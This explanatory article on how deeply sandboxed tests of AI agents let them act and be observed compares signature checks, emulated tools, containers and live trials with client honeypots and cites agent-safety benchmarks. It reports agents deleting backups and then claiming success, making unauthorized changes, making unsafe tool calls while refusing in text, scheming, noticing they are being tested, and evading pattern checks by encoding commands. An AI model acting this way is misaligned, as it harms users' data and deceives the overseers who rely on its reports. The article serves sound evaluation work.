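# Interaction depth in sandboxed tests of AI agents for unanticipated behaviour

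## What interaction depth means

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through tools. It requests an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and requests another, until it finishes or somebody stops it. Because an agent can delete files and send messages, a careful developer first tests it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions can take effect without reaching real systems. Interaction depth is how much the agent can do in such a test and how much of the result the evaluator can observe. In a very shallow test, a program compares the agent's output with a list of known bad patterns (a signature check), and no action takes effect. In a deep test, the agent has working tools on a working machine, and the evaluator inspects what changed.

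Depth matters most for unanticipated behaviour, which here means actions for which the evaluator had written no specific check before the run. The same deletion can therefore be anticipated in one test and unanticipated in another, depending on which checks the evaluator wrote. An unanticipated action may or may not do harm.

### The parts of a test

The model only produces text, including tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and supply its arguments. A surrounding program, the harness, executes each request and returns the result to the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an evaluation of "an agent" therefore measures the harness and the model together.

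A run leaves two kinds of evidence. The trace is the ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The environment state consists of the files, database records, accounts, settings and processes that the agent's actions can alter. The two may not match. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

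Something then has to turn the evidence into a verdict. Software testers call that procedure an oracle: it decides whether a run succeeded or did damage, and it needs a standard to decide by. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which introduces SABench, a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, uses an authorization set, meaning the changes that the user's request permits. Collateral damage is then a subtraction:

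$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

Here $W(\tau)$ is the set of changes that the agent successfully made in the trace $\tau$, $A_{\text{explicit}}$ is what the user authorized, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ adds a few bookkeeping changes. Whatever survives the subtraction counts, whether or not anyone foresaw it. The evaluator has to write down what the task allows, which is usually a short list, and can skip the endless list of what it forbids. ("Damage" is a slightly strong word for the result: it means unpermitted, and the oracle does not measure how bad the consequences were.)

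### One deletion, three tests

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent a Linux server whose disk is 94 per cent full and asks it to free up some space. The agent writes a short Python program, `tidy.py`, which searches the directories for files over one gigabyte that nobody has opened for ninety days and deletes each one with Python's `unlink` method. Of the fourteen files it deletes, thirteen are old logs and temporary archives, and one is the only backup of the customer database, which nobody had needed to open. The agent reports that it has removed stale files and that the disk is now 61 per cent full.

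The evaluator's signature check searches for a list of destructive commands, including `rm`, `shred` and `mkfs`. The agent ran `python3 tidy.py`. Neither that command nor the program's code contains anything on the list, so the check finds no match and the run passes. The evaluator can add `unlink` to the list afterwards, but a program can also destroy a file by opening it for writing or by renaming another file over it, and many harmless programs use `unlink` to delete their own temporary files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that in 52 of them a filter had checked a command's text and missed its effect.

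If the server is replaced with an emulated tool, a language model or a prepared script supplies the replies and nothing is executed. Given the same command, the emulator returns something plausible, such as a report that fourteen files were removed and 310 gigabytes freed. No real files existed, so there is no fact about whether one of them was a backup. If the emulator happens to invent a list of file names that includes `customers.dump`, a careful reader of the trace will catch the problem, but if it invents fourteen logs, the same agent with the same program looks fine. The test still has some value because a reviewer can see from the code of `tidy.py`, though not from the emulator's replies, that the program picks files by size and age without checking what they are.

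In a real container, an isolated system that runs actual programs on its own files, the deletion happens. The evaluator compares the disk before and after, and the resulting state diff lists fourteen missing files, including `/srv/archive/customers.dump`. Nobody has to anticipate the `unlink` call for the diff to record its effect, but the test can show the loss of a backup only if someone put one on the disk. The diff lists the backup and the old logs in the same way. An authorization set that permits deletions only under `/var/log` and `/tmp` would distinguish them.

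The agent's closing message would not have helped. In 68 per cent of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People file such reports after something has gone wrong, so the figure describes known incidents and doesn't measure how common they are. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) scores each run by comparing the database before and after, and never counts the agent's own account as evidence.

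The disk-space case is invented, but something similar seems to have happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder said that a coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider, causing a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds his explanation that the backups were lost because they were on the same storage volume as the live data. Both reports rely on the founder's account. If he is right, the worst of the damage came from how the provider laid out its storage, and a check on the wording of the call would have found little sign of the danger.

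### Client honeypots

The terms "low interaction" and "high interaction" come from work on honeypots by computer security researchers, who faced the same choice about twenty years ago. A honeypot is a decoy computer set up to be attacked. The traditional kind is a server that waits for attackers. A client honeypot visits web servers, as a browser would, to find out which of them attack their visitors.

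HoneyC, the low-interaction version, emulates only the essential features of a browser and matches each server's response against signatures (Seifert, Welch and Komisarczuk, *HoneyC*, 2006). Attackers prevent a match by disguising their code. *HoneyC / News* (Seifert, 2007) describes one remedy, a tool that re-encodes the contents of existing rules for Snort, an intrusion-detection program, using various schemes. A new rule works if the malicious page happens to use the same scheme.

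HoneyMonkey, from Microsoft Research, is a high-interaction design whose main check uses no signatures. Wang, Beck and colleagues (2006), in *Automated Web Patrol with Strider HoneyMonkeys*, ran real copies of Windows XP in virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software. In each one, a "monkey program" opened Internet Explorer, loaded a page and waited about two minutes. It clicked on nothing, so no user had agreed to install anything. Any program file or entry in the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) that appeared outside the browser's own folders therefore meant that the page had broken into the machine. The system then destroyed the infected machine and started a clean one.

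The work had three stages. Unpatched machines first visited many pages at once and, when something changed, re-tested those pages one at a time. Other unpatched machines then followed redirects from the attacking pages to find the rest of the network behind them. Finally, machines with all or nearly all of Microsoft's patches kept revisiting the known attack pages.

That last step is how HoneyMonkey found attacks for which no fix existed. If a page changes files on an unpatched machine, it is attacking, but the attack may be years old. A fully patched machine has every fix Microsoft has published, so a page that still changes its files must be using a zero-day exploit, an attack on a hole that has no fix. The evaluator can find such an attack by running the same check in a different environment, without having to describe the attack in advance.

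In their first experiment Wang and colleagues scanned 16,190 suspicious addresses and found 207 that attacked, or 1.28 per cent. Following the redirects raised the number to 752. How many of those succeeded depended heavily on the machine:

| Windows XP machine (May/June 2005) | Addresses that broke in |
|---|---|
| Service Pack 1, unpatched | 688 |
| Service Pack 2, unpatched | 204 |
| Service Pack 2, partially patched | 17 |
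| Service Pack 2, fully patched | 0 |

In early July 2005, within two and a half hours of scanning, a patched machine caught its first exploit page, which used a flaw in a Windows component called javaprxy.dll. Microsoft already knew about the flaw but had no patch ready and did not know whether anyone was using it. Over the next five days, 26 of the 752 addresses switched to the new attack.

Capture-HPC, an open-source system from Victoria University of Wellington, applied the same principle to a larger list. The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy* (2008) reports that twelve copies visited 302,812 addresses in May 2007 while monitoring files, registry and processes. An exclusion list filtered out changes that ordinary browsing causes, such as writes to the browser's cache. The system flagged 306 addresses. Public blacklists contained only 12 per cent of the malicious servers behind these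 addresses, so visiting the pages exposed many servers that the lists had missed. Yet when the researchers blocked everything on the blacklists, only one of the 306 attacks still worked. Most of the pages fetched their attack code from a few central servers, which the lists seem to have covered.

### What depth cost, and what it missed

The deep designs were slow. A HoneyMonkey computer checked 500 to 700 pages a day when each page had its own virtual machine, and eventually 8,000 when several pages shared one. When Wang and colleagues scanned a million popular addresses, 0.071 per cent attacked, so a single computer checking one page per virtual machine would have found an attack about every two or three days.

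They also missed some attacks. An attack that starts after the honeypot has stopped waiting goes undetected. Malicious code can check whether it is running in a virtual machine and do nothing if it is. Some pages attack on only a fraction of visits, and the Honeynet Project found attack kits that attack each visiting IP address only once. Other attacks change nothing on the machine. For example, a server that only reads the visitor's browsing history creates no new file for Capture-HPC to detect.

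Hybrid designs put a fast filter in front of the real system. Seifert's doctoral thesis, *Cost-effective Detection of Drive-by-Download Attacks with Hybrid Client Honeypots* (posted online in 2021), describes lightweight honeypots that inspect pages at high speed and forward only the likely attackers to a high-interaction honeypot for final classification. This cut the cost of finding malicious pages by a factor of nine. However, the high-interaction honeypot never visits pages that the lightweight ones don't forward, so it can detect a new kind of attack only if the page looks suspicious enough to be forwarded.

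### How far the comparison carries to agents

The way of judging carries over best. Capture-HPC's exclusion list and SABench's authorization set both describe the permitted changes, so that any other change stands out. Running real tools does not provide this benefit by itself. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) notes that agent benchmarks now run real calls and grade the state that the agent leaves behind, but according to *ClashBench* (2026), they primarily score the requested task. An oracle that checks only whether the disk has free space would pass the agent that deleted the backup, whether or not the test ran in a container.

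The permitted changes are much harder to list for an agent than for a monkey program. A monkey program that clicks on nothing should change almost nothing, so one exclusion list could serve for 300,000 addresses. An agent has to change things to do its job, and what it may change differs from task to task. Reasonable people will disagree, for example, about whether "free up some space" covers emptying another user's trash folder.

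Agent tests also have no obvious counterpart to HoneyMonkey's patched machine. Microsoft's patches gave the HoneyMonkey team an outside definition of "already known", but an evaluator of agents has only the checks they happened to write.

A server attacks a honeypot from outside, but an agent under test works inside the environment, where it may be able to list the processes, read the logs and work out how the evaluator has set up the machine. Exploit code that has already broken in can do some of this too, and Wang and colleagues were adding signed logs in case it tampered with the record. But an agent, unlike an exploit running a fixed program, may plan over many steps and change course depending on what it finds. It can also schedule a deletion for next week without the risk a malicious web page faces when it waits too long, which is that real users close the browser. And a model may recognise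 that it is in a test (evaluation awareness), much as malware detects a virtual machine.

The biggest difference is probably that a honeypot is meant to detect an attacker, while an agent can do damage without one. *Task Success Is Not Enough* gave benign office requests to 11 models in 2,211 runs, and 15.2 per cent of the runs included at least one change that the user had not authorized. The tasks contained deliberate traps, so this is not an estimate for ordinary office work. The 45 tasks with an ambiguous request also raised the figure. In those tasks, any change before a clarifying question counted as a violation, and the rate was 38.8 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent on the rest. Even 8.4 per cent is high for requests in which neither the user nor an outsider was trying to cause harm.

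## Choosing how far the agent may act

The 8.4 per cent figure comes from email, calendar and ticket tasks, in which an agent has no disk to wipe, so it is of limited use to a company that wants to put an agent on its servers. Before choosing a depth, an evaluator should therefore write down the claim the test is meant to support. An evaluator can test whether a model knows that deleting the only backup is a mistake by asking it, but a claim that an agent will not delete backups on the company's servers has to be tested on a server with backups on it.

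### Starting from the claim

Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, describe an evaluation as a function

$$E: \mathcal{X} \rightarrow \mathcal{Y}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the evidence that the evaluator accepts and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible judgments. For a chatbot the evidence may be one answer. For an agent it includes the trace and the changes in the environment state. They call an evaluation interactive only if what the system meets next depends on what it did earlier, and if that dependence matters for the judgment. A dialogue whose ten turns the evaluator wrote in advance does not qualify. A single tool call can, if its result changes what the agent faces next.

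Xuan and colleagues see no universally best point between realism and control, and they don't want every test to become an expensive simulation. They ask evaluators to state which conditions of real use the environment reproduces, which it leaves out, and what they can claim as a result. They also want a written protocol that covers the starting state, the allowed actions, the stopping rule and what persists between runs. These details affect which behaviours a test can reveal. For example, an agent that gets only one attempt can't try something drastic after a failure.

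Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a stricter rule. They list fifteen properties of a test set-up, such as how much the evaluator can observe, how well the set-up contains harm, whether somebody else can repeat the run, and whether any evidence links its results to real use. For a claim $D$, the evaluator picks the properties that the claim cannot do without, $\text{Rel}(D)$, and grades the evidence for each one, $e(d)$, as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The lowest grade caps the claim:

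$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \min_{d \in \text{Rel}(D)} e(d)$$

Their example for software agents uses WebArena, a set of self-hosted web applications, and ToolSandbox, whose tools act on a stored state. Suppose an agent completes most of its tasks there and somebody concludes that it is safe on real accounts. With complete traces and a fixed version of the tasks, observation and reproducibility can be rated "strong". But the whole claim is rated "absent" because nobody has shown that permission limits would hold on a real account, and further sandboxed runs, however many, would not raise that rating. The runs do support the narrower claim that the agent completes these tasks with the tools it had.

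The rule does not give a probability of harm, and Singh and colleagues assign the grades by judgment, without new experiments. The grade also depends on who draws up $\text{Rel}(D)$. An evaluator who forgets that the deployed agent will have internet access will leave out a property that would have lowered the grade. Still, the rule is a useful guard against adding more of what a test already has.

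### Six levels of depth

Interaction depth has no standard scale. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts benchmarks into five levels of fidelity. The six levels below follow those closely but put simulated networks in a separate level, because access to a second machine lets an agent do things it could not do on one.

In tests that use recorded logs, the agent does nothing or takes only one step. R-Judge shows a model 569 records of agents at work and tests whether it recognises the risks. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-4o was right 74.4 per cent of the time and most other models did little better than chance. PrivacyLens supplies the history of a task and judges the one action that the model takes next. The evaluator can see everything in these tests, but they show little of the agent's behaviour. *PrivacyFlow* (2026)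 calls them useful sanity checks and notes that they miss information which an agent carries from one step into another. They also cannot show an agent building on its own earlier mistake, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a minor early error can grow into a high-impact action in this way.

With **emulated tools**, the agent can take many steps and use tools that nobody has built. The evaluator sees only the trace, which shows an effect only if the emulator or script happens to supply it, as with the lost backup. The replies may also be too generic. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated and real versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace application, using 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures, and the same starting state for both versions. Simulations based only on the tools' documentation returned generic error messages where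 the real server returned specific codes. Simulations that also drew on the tools' observed behaviour came much closer to the real replies. The study did not measure safety, but an error is a likely point for an agent to start improvising, and a vague error may prompt different improvisation from a precise one.

**Working tools over a simulated database.** A programmer writes functions such as `delete_file` or `refund_order`, and each call changes records in a small database. The evaluator can detect almost every change by comparing the records before and after the run. But the agent can do only what the functions allow. The disk-cleaning agent would have to delete files through `delete_file` and could not write its program `tidy.py`.

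Many of these tests also simulate the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people in the role of the user, with the same agent and the same 165 tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. The simulated users gave more information at the start and pushed back less when things went wrong. If an agent acts rashly only when a user gets annoyed, these simulated users will rarely trigger that behaviour.

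In a **container with real software**, the agent has a shell, so it can write programs, install packages, schedule a job for next week or edit the logs. The evaluator can compare files, databases, settings and processes if the test was set up to capture them. Anything outside the container is missing. In the PocketOS case, the deletion went through a call to a cloud provider, which would have failed in a container without an imitation of that provider.

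**Simulated networks**, which security researchers call cyber ranges, consist of several machines with accounts, services and traffic between them. The agent can find a password on one machine and use it on another. The disk-cleaning agent, for example, might log in to the backup server and delete files there to free up space. Singh and colleagues note that a range lets analysts set an attacker's initial access, watch how the defences respond and replay the break-in. The evaluator can record network traffic as well as the state of each machine. The simulation still lacks real outsiders, such as customers who might complain or colleagues who might ask why the backups have stopped.

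**Live systems.** On real accounts and websites, any behaviour is possible in principle, but a sensible evaluator will block the worst. Supervised field trials, as Singh and colleagues describe them, run under restricted authority and carry risks of direct harm and lost privacy. The agent's effects are also often harder to observe, because an evaluator can't copy another company's servers before and after a run. Some experiments are off limits. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tests search agents, simulates its attacks because manipulating real search rankings could harm other people. It warns against treating its attack success rates as estimates of how often deployed agents fail.

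Most existing benchmarks fall in the middle of this range. Of the 40 that Li and colleagues count, 34 are "sandboxed", 4 run in containers, 1 is live and 1 has a language model emulate its tools. They use "sandboxed" narrowly, for real or structured tool interfaces in an isolated environment, which mostly corresponds to working tools over a simulated database. In 26 of the 40, the agent gets only a fixed, bounded set of tools.

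### Realism, permissions and observation

An evaluator can separately choose how realistic the environment is, what the agent may do in it, and how much of its state to inspect. For example, the agent can have a read-only account on a faithful copy of a production server, or administrator rights on a toy database. In either case, the evaluator can read only the agent's final message or compare the environment's whole state before and after the run. Moving from a simulated database to a container usually changes all three, because the environment becomes more realistic, the agent gains a shell, and the evaluator has more state to inspect. People then attribute whatever the test finds to realism.

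An agent's permissions alone can greatly change the result of a test. In *Evaluating and understanding scheming propensity in LLM agents*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour such as self-preservation and resource acquisition. Li and colleagues report that removing a single tool cut the rate from 59 to 3 per cent. If the evaluators had left that tool out from the start, they would have seen little of this behaviour. Li and colleagues point out more generally that when an agent has little power, it is hard to tell whether it is safe or merely unable to do harm.

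Observation matters even when the agent's behaviour stays exactly the same. *Mind the GAP* (2026) counts cases in which a model refuses a request in its text and attempts the forbidden tool call anyway. Its main measure is

$$P(\text{unsafe tool call} \mid \text{safe text})$$

or the share of apparently safe answers that came with an unsafe call. The share ranged from 1.0 per cent, for Claude with a prompt that stressed safety, to 79.3 per cent, for GPT-5.2 with a prompt that encouraged tool use. An evaluator who read only the text would have passed all of these cases. Something similar happens when several agents work together. Li and colleagues cite AgentLeak, a privacy benchmark in which checks on the final output missed 41.7 per cent of the violations, since agents also leak information in messages to one another. Neither result required a more realistic world. The evaluators only had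 to look at more of the run.

A test can also be realistic in some ways and unrealistic in others. For example, it might use real software with an unnaturally patient user, or a convincing set of company files that nobody else ever edits.

### Do deeper tests report more unsafe behaviour?

Li and colleagues claim that more realistic benchmarks "consistently report higher unsafe rates" than less realistic ones that test similar risks. Their main evidence is that OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents real tools in containers, reports unsafe behaviour in 50 to 86 per cent of cases, compared with 23.9 per cent for ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools' replies.

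These figures are not directly comparable. The 23.9 per cent is the failure rate of the safest agent that ToolEmu tested, whereas the 50 to 86 per cent range counts only tasks where OpenAgentSafety considers the agent vulnerable. ToolEmu dates from 2023 and OpenAgentSafety from 2025, so the models differ, as do the tasks and the scoring. Li and colleagues also code ToolEmu's agents as having constrained tools and OpenAgentSafety's agents as having open ones, so permissions changed along with realism. The survey did not re-run either benchmark.

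Other entries in the survey show the opposite pattern. Agent-SafetyBench, which Li and colleagues code as sandboxed, reports an average behavioural safety score of only 30.4 per cent. SafePro, also sandboxed, finds unsafe rates around or above 50 per cent for most models. Yet on ODCV-Bench, which runs in containers, 11 of the 12 models compared have misalignment rates below 50 per cent. Comparing these benchmarks is as unfair as comparing ToolEmu with OpenAgentSafety, but it is enough to show that the word "consistently" is too strong.

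The survey has a better argument for the claim elsewhere. Li and colleagues compare the same 12 models on two benchmarks for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. On InjecAgent, which they code as sandboxed, the attack never worked against 10 of the models. On AgentDojo, which they code as containerized, it succeeded between 40 and 100 per cent of the time. However, the two benchmarks use different tasks and attacks, and another table in the survey describes AgentDojo's environment as a tool-use simulation. The 100 per cent rates were for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is odd enough that they should be checked. Li and colleagues defend these rates on the grounds that results agree across AgentDojo's workspaces, but a scoring error would produce the same agreement.

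It is also unclear whether a more realistic test should find more harm or less. A realistic system gives an agent more to damage, but it is also harder to use. In WASP, a test of web agents that Li and colleagues classify as live, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86 per cent of cases, but agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted, which its developers call "security by incompetence". *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on websites, phones and simulated robots, attributes much of the variation in its results to differences in task complexity and available tools.

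The way to settle this is to run the same tasks at two depths. A few studies come close.

*Privacy in Action* (2025) built versions of PrivacyLens, the benchmark that judges one action after a prepared history, in which agents make their own tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Leak rates were generally higher in these live versions, particularly for agents without an added privacy safeguard. In one version agents also exchanged messages with each other, and those without the safeguard leaked in 24.3 per cent of cases, but adding the messages made little difference compared with tool calls alone. *Privacy in Action* also examined scenarios where the safeguard had worked on the prepared history but failed live, and attributes this to failed and redundant tool calls in the live runs, which a prepared history leaves out. This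 comparison is the most relevant one for software agents. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on case studies.

The cleanest design comes from simulated robotics. *RT-Safe* (2026) ran 288 model-task pairs in two modes, one where the world froze while the model was thinking and one where it kept moving. The starting positions and available actions were the same, but the instructions about timing differed. When the world kept moving, collisions during the agent's own actions rose from 3.31 to 6.38 per episode, and contacts while the model was thinking rose from zero to 34.31. The zero is not evidence of the agent's caution, because nothing can run into the agent in a frozen world. Software tests have the same limitation when the database can't change between calls, because they miss cases where a colleague edits a record after the agent has read it and before the agent overwrites it.

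*ANCHOR* (2026) uses one model as an auditor to build scenarios for an agent working at a command line. Its developers then gave the auditor tools for making each scenario more realistic with additions such as ordinary-looking files and working company databases. The overall harm score rose only from 82.1 to 85.9, but a score for how far the agent went beyond explicit requests rose from 29.6 to 55.2. The second score is more useful for finding unanticipated behaviour, and an average harm score would have hidden its increase. The new databases also gave the agent more to act on, so the study cannot separate the effect of realism from that of permissions. The tasks may also have differed between the two conditions, because the auditor writes the scenarios.

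These studies suggest that some unsafe behaviour probably appears only when an agent acts in a responsive environment. They don't show how to predict the results of deeper tests from shallower ones, and none of them runs the same tasks both with emulated tools and in a container. RAS-Eval looks convenient for trying that comparison, since Li and colleagues describe it as supporting both simulated and real tools.

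### A decision table

When the evaluator knows which behaviour to look for, the suitable test that takes the least effort is the shallowest one in which that behaviour could happen and leave a visible sign. Unanticipated behaviour is harder to test for because nobody can say in advance which tool it would need. The safer default is to give the agent the same permissions it will have when deployed, including those the test task does not seem to require. Restricting it to the minimum makes the test tidier but prevents much of the unexpected behaviour the test was meant to find.

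| Claim to support | Shallowest suitable level | Permissions in the test | What to observe | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises a harmful action in a record | Recorded logs | None | The model's verdict | Whether it would take that action itself |
| The agent does not request dangerous calls in a described situation | Emulated tools | Any tool the emulator can imitate | Every call and its arguments | Real effects and real error messages |
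| The agent changes only the records its task permits | Working tools over a simulated database | The same functions as in deployment | The whole database, before and after | Anything that needs a shell or a program |
| The agent does no unlisted damage on one machine | Container with real software | The same shell and account rights as in deployment | Files, databases, settings and processes | Other machines and outside services |
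| The agent stays on the machines assigned to it | Simulated network | The same credentials and connections as in deployment | The state of each machine and the traffic between them | Reactions of real people and companies |
| The agent is safe on real accounts | Supervised live trial, after the relevant tests above | Narrow at first, with human approval for risky actions | Every call, every human intervention and the provider's logs | Rare failures and whatever the restrictions blocked |

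## Tests that match known patterns or simulate the tools

A signature check works on text, so an evaluator can apply it at any depth, whether to a recorded log, a run with emulated tools, or the trace from a real container. Evaluators can run signature checks and tests with emulated tools thousands of times, and they need to know what each can miss.

### Writing and measuring a signature check

A rule can match a tool's name, its arguments or the text of the agent's messages. It may be an exact string, a regular expression (a compact description of a family of strings) or a combination of conditions. A program applies every rule to each step of the trace and records the matches. These invented rules show the typical errors:

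| What the rule reads | Example of a rule | Harmless action that matches | Harmful action that escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Contains `rm -rf` | Clearing the agent's own temporary folder | Running `python3 tidy.py` |
| Tool name | Any call to `delete_file` | Deleting a log that the user named | Overwriting a file with `write_file` |
| Arguments | Email recipient outside the company | Answering a customer | Posting the same text on a public page |
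| Message text | Contains "password" | Advising the user to change a password | Printing the password on its own |

To measure how well pattern-matching rules work, the evaluator needs examples already labelled harmful or harmless. The evaluator uses some of them to write the rules and decide how many matches should raise an alarm, then tests the finished rules on the rest. Testing on the same examples used to write the rules would make them look more accurate than they are.

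Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, followed this procedure for agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions, scripts and settings that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. They collected 700 skills and held back 140 for the final test, 80 malicious and 60 benign. One of their scanners used YARA, a common format for rules that match strings and byte patterns in files. With an alarm at 11 or more matches, it flagged 73 of the malicious skills and 49 of the benign ones. That gives three error rates:

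$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{7}{80} \approx 9\% \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{49}{60} \approx 82\% \qquad \text{wrong flags} = \frac{49}{49+73} \approx 40\%$$

The third rate depends on how common malicious skills are. They made up more than half of this test set but seem much rarer elsewhere. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 as malicious by running suspects in a sandbox. At the same miss and false positive rates, the YARA rules would flag about 143 of those 157 and roughly 80,000 others, far too many to review by hand. An evaluator who scans ordinary agent runs probably faces a similar imbalance, since most of what an agent does is harmless.

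The benign skills triggered more YARA rule matches on average than the malicious ones, 106 against 60, so a higher alarm threshold would not have helped. Truong-Le and colleagues point out that legitimate developer tools also download packages, read credentials and contact outside services.

### New forms of a known action

An agent can move a deletion into a program, as with `tidy.py`, but it can also encode a command, or write half of it to a file and run it later. Each new rule covers one more form of a command, and a rule broad enough to cover many forms starts to match ordinary work.

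Some harmful actions don't look suspicious. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes skills that add a hidden recipient to an email, and skills whose helper script does the requested job but also changes a setting. The email call itself is normal, and whether the extra address is wrong depends on whom the user wanted to write to. A rule can therefore catch it only if the evaluator lists the permitted recipients for each task, which means writing an authorization set instead of a list of forbidden patterns.

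Zhuang and colleagues built 91 tasks with malicious skills, mostly by adding attacks to popular harmless ones, and 50 tasks with benign skills. A rule-based scanner from Cisco flagged 26 of the 91, and a set of regular expressions flagged 31. VirusTotal, an online malware-scanning service, flagged none. Cisco's rules had caught 73 of 80 in the set of skills that Truong-Le and colleagues collected. The two teams may have configured the scanner differently, but a gap this large suggests that the catch rate depends on the test set as much as on the scanner.

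The language model GPT-5.4-mini did far better than the rules without running anything. It read the same files and flagged 80 of the 91 malicious tasks, with 2 false alarms among the 50 benign ones. Zhuang and colleagues wrote both the model's prompt and most of the attacks, which may have helped it. Still, the rules' fixed patterns seem to explain much of their failure, since a reader who considers what the instructions in the files would lead to can catch many attacks before execution.

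### Pattern matching compared with execution

When Zhuang and colleagues ran the malicious tasks, the attacks succeeded in 17 to 75 of the 91, depending on the model and the harness. These numbers are not directly comparable with the 26 that Cisco's rules flagged, because a scan examines only the package, while the result of a run also depends on the agent. With the same minimal tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 17 of the attacks and Kimi K2.6 carried out 75, but a scan of the package would give the same result for both models. The runs are also limited, because Zhuang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it produces evidence that they specified in advance.

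In a closer comparison, Truong-Le and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 try out each skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes while the system logged processes, network traffic and file changes. They then gave different combinations of evidence to the same group of reasoning models, which decided whether each skill was malicious.

| Evidence supplied | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 |
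|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 |
| Files and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| Files and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| Files, rule matches and sandbox record | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record helped the models most. Rule matches alone made them so cautious that they missed 52 malicious skills, but adding the matches to the sandbox record helped them find five more.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of execution, for two reasons. First, the sandbox was instructed to skip dangerous actions and record them, so its record includes commands that never ran and remarks by Claude Opus 4.8 about the skill. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a second model having read the files. Second, half of the malicious skills in the full collection came from MalSkillBench, a benchmark that keeps a generated sample only if its malicious behaviour has appeared in a sandbox, so another sandbox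 should do well on the samples it keeps.

Running a skill can miss malicious code that pattern matching can find, because pattern matching covers every line of a file, including lines that the run never reaches. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, 4,130 skills looked suspicious in the initial scan but did nothing malicious during a 60-second run. Two researchers read 413 of them and classified 93.2 per cent as dormant malware, which waits for a trigger such as a set delay or a production server's name. Another 1.9 per cent stored an attack in one session and launched it in a later one.

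### When a fixed pattern is enough

A signature check can catch every instance of an action if the environment offers only one way to perform it. Suppose an agent can move money only through a tool called `transfer_funds`, and the task involves no payment. A rule that flags any call to that tool will catch every transfer the agent requests. If the agent also has a shell and a bank password, it could move money without calling the tool, and the rule would miss the transfer. Signature checks therefore become less reliable as the agent's tools become more general, which is also when an evaluator has most reason to worry about unanticipated behaviour.

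Tests that match known patterns also work well as regression tests. After an incident like the one at PocketOS, a developer can add a check for the exact call that deleted the storage volume and run it on every new version of the agent. A match shows that the old failure has returned, but the check would miss a deletion made through a different call.

Matching exact strings also works well when the evaluator chose the strings. A fake password planted in only one file (a canary) should never appear in an outgoing message, so a match is almost certainly meaningful. However, an agent that encodes the password will evade the check. Matching is also fast, so a scan can select cases for slower tests.

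### How an emulated tool produces a result

An emulated tool starts as a description of its inputs and outputs. *HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives its agents emulated tools, including some for hospital records. As described, one of these takes a patient's identifier and an action (list, create, update or delete), and returns any records and a value showing whether the operation succeeded.

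When the agent requests a tool call, a second language model, the emulator, receives the request along with instructions about the scenario and invents a reply in the required format. If the agent asks to delete a record, the reply may be just `{"success": true}`.

The emulator has no table of patients to update, so the removal of a record shows only in the text of the run so far. The emulator has to take that text into account when it writes its next reply. If the agent looks up the same patient ten steps later, a consistent emulator will report that no such record exists.

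When the run ends, another model judges the trace. In HAICOSYSTEM, the judge has a checklist, hidden from the agent, of safe and risky outcomes for each scenario. It also rates broader categories, such as risks to systems and to legal rights, so it can flag harm that nobody put on the checklist, which a signature check cannot do. Domain experts reviewed 100 runs and found the judge 90 per cent accurate at identifying risks that could carry over to the real world.

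### What ToolEmu's 68.8 per cent measures

Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced the testing of agents with simulated tools in 2023 with ToolEmu. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-4 imitated 311 tools from 36 toolkits in 144 test cases. The simulated user means well but leaves information out of the request, and the harm comes from how the agent fills the gap, for example by sending money to the wrong person. Human reviewers judged 68.8 per cent of the failures that ToolEmu identified to be real-world risks.

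Li and colleagues call the remaining 31.2 per cent a "false positive rate", which is a mistake. Let $TP$ be the number of flags that reviewers confirmed, $FP$ the number they did not confirm, and $TN$ the number of harmless runs without a flag. Treating every unconfirmed flag as wrong, the two quantities are

$$\text{unconfirmed share} = \frac{FP}{FP + TP} = 31.2\% \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

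The second measure, the false positive rate, depends on $TN$, the number of harmless runs that were not flagged, which can't be calculated from the 68.8 per cent alone. If 31 unconfirmed flags came from 310 harmless runs, the false positive rate would be 10 per cent, and if they came from 62, it would be 50 per cent. For the YARA rules, the two measures were 40 and 82 per cent, so confusing them can make a test look much better or worse than it is. Neither measure counts the failures that ToolEmu missed.

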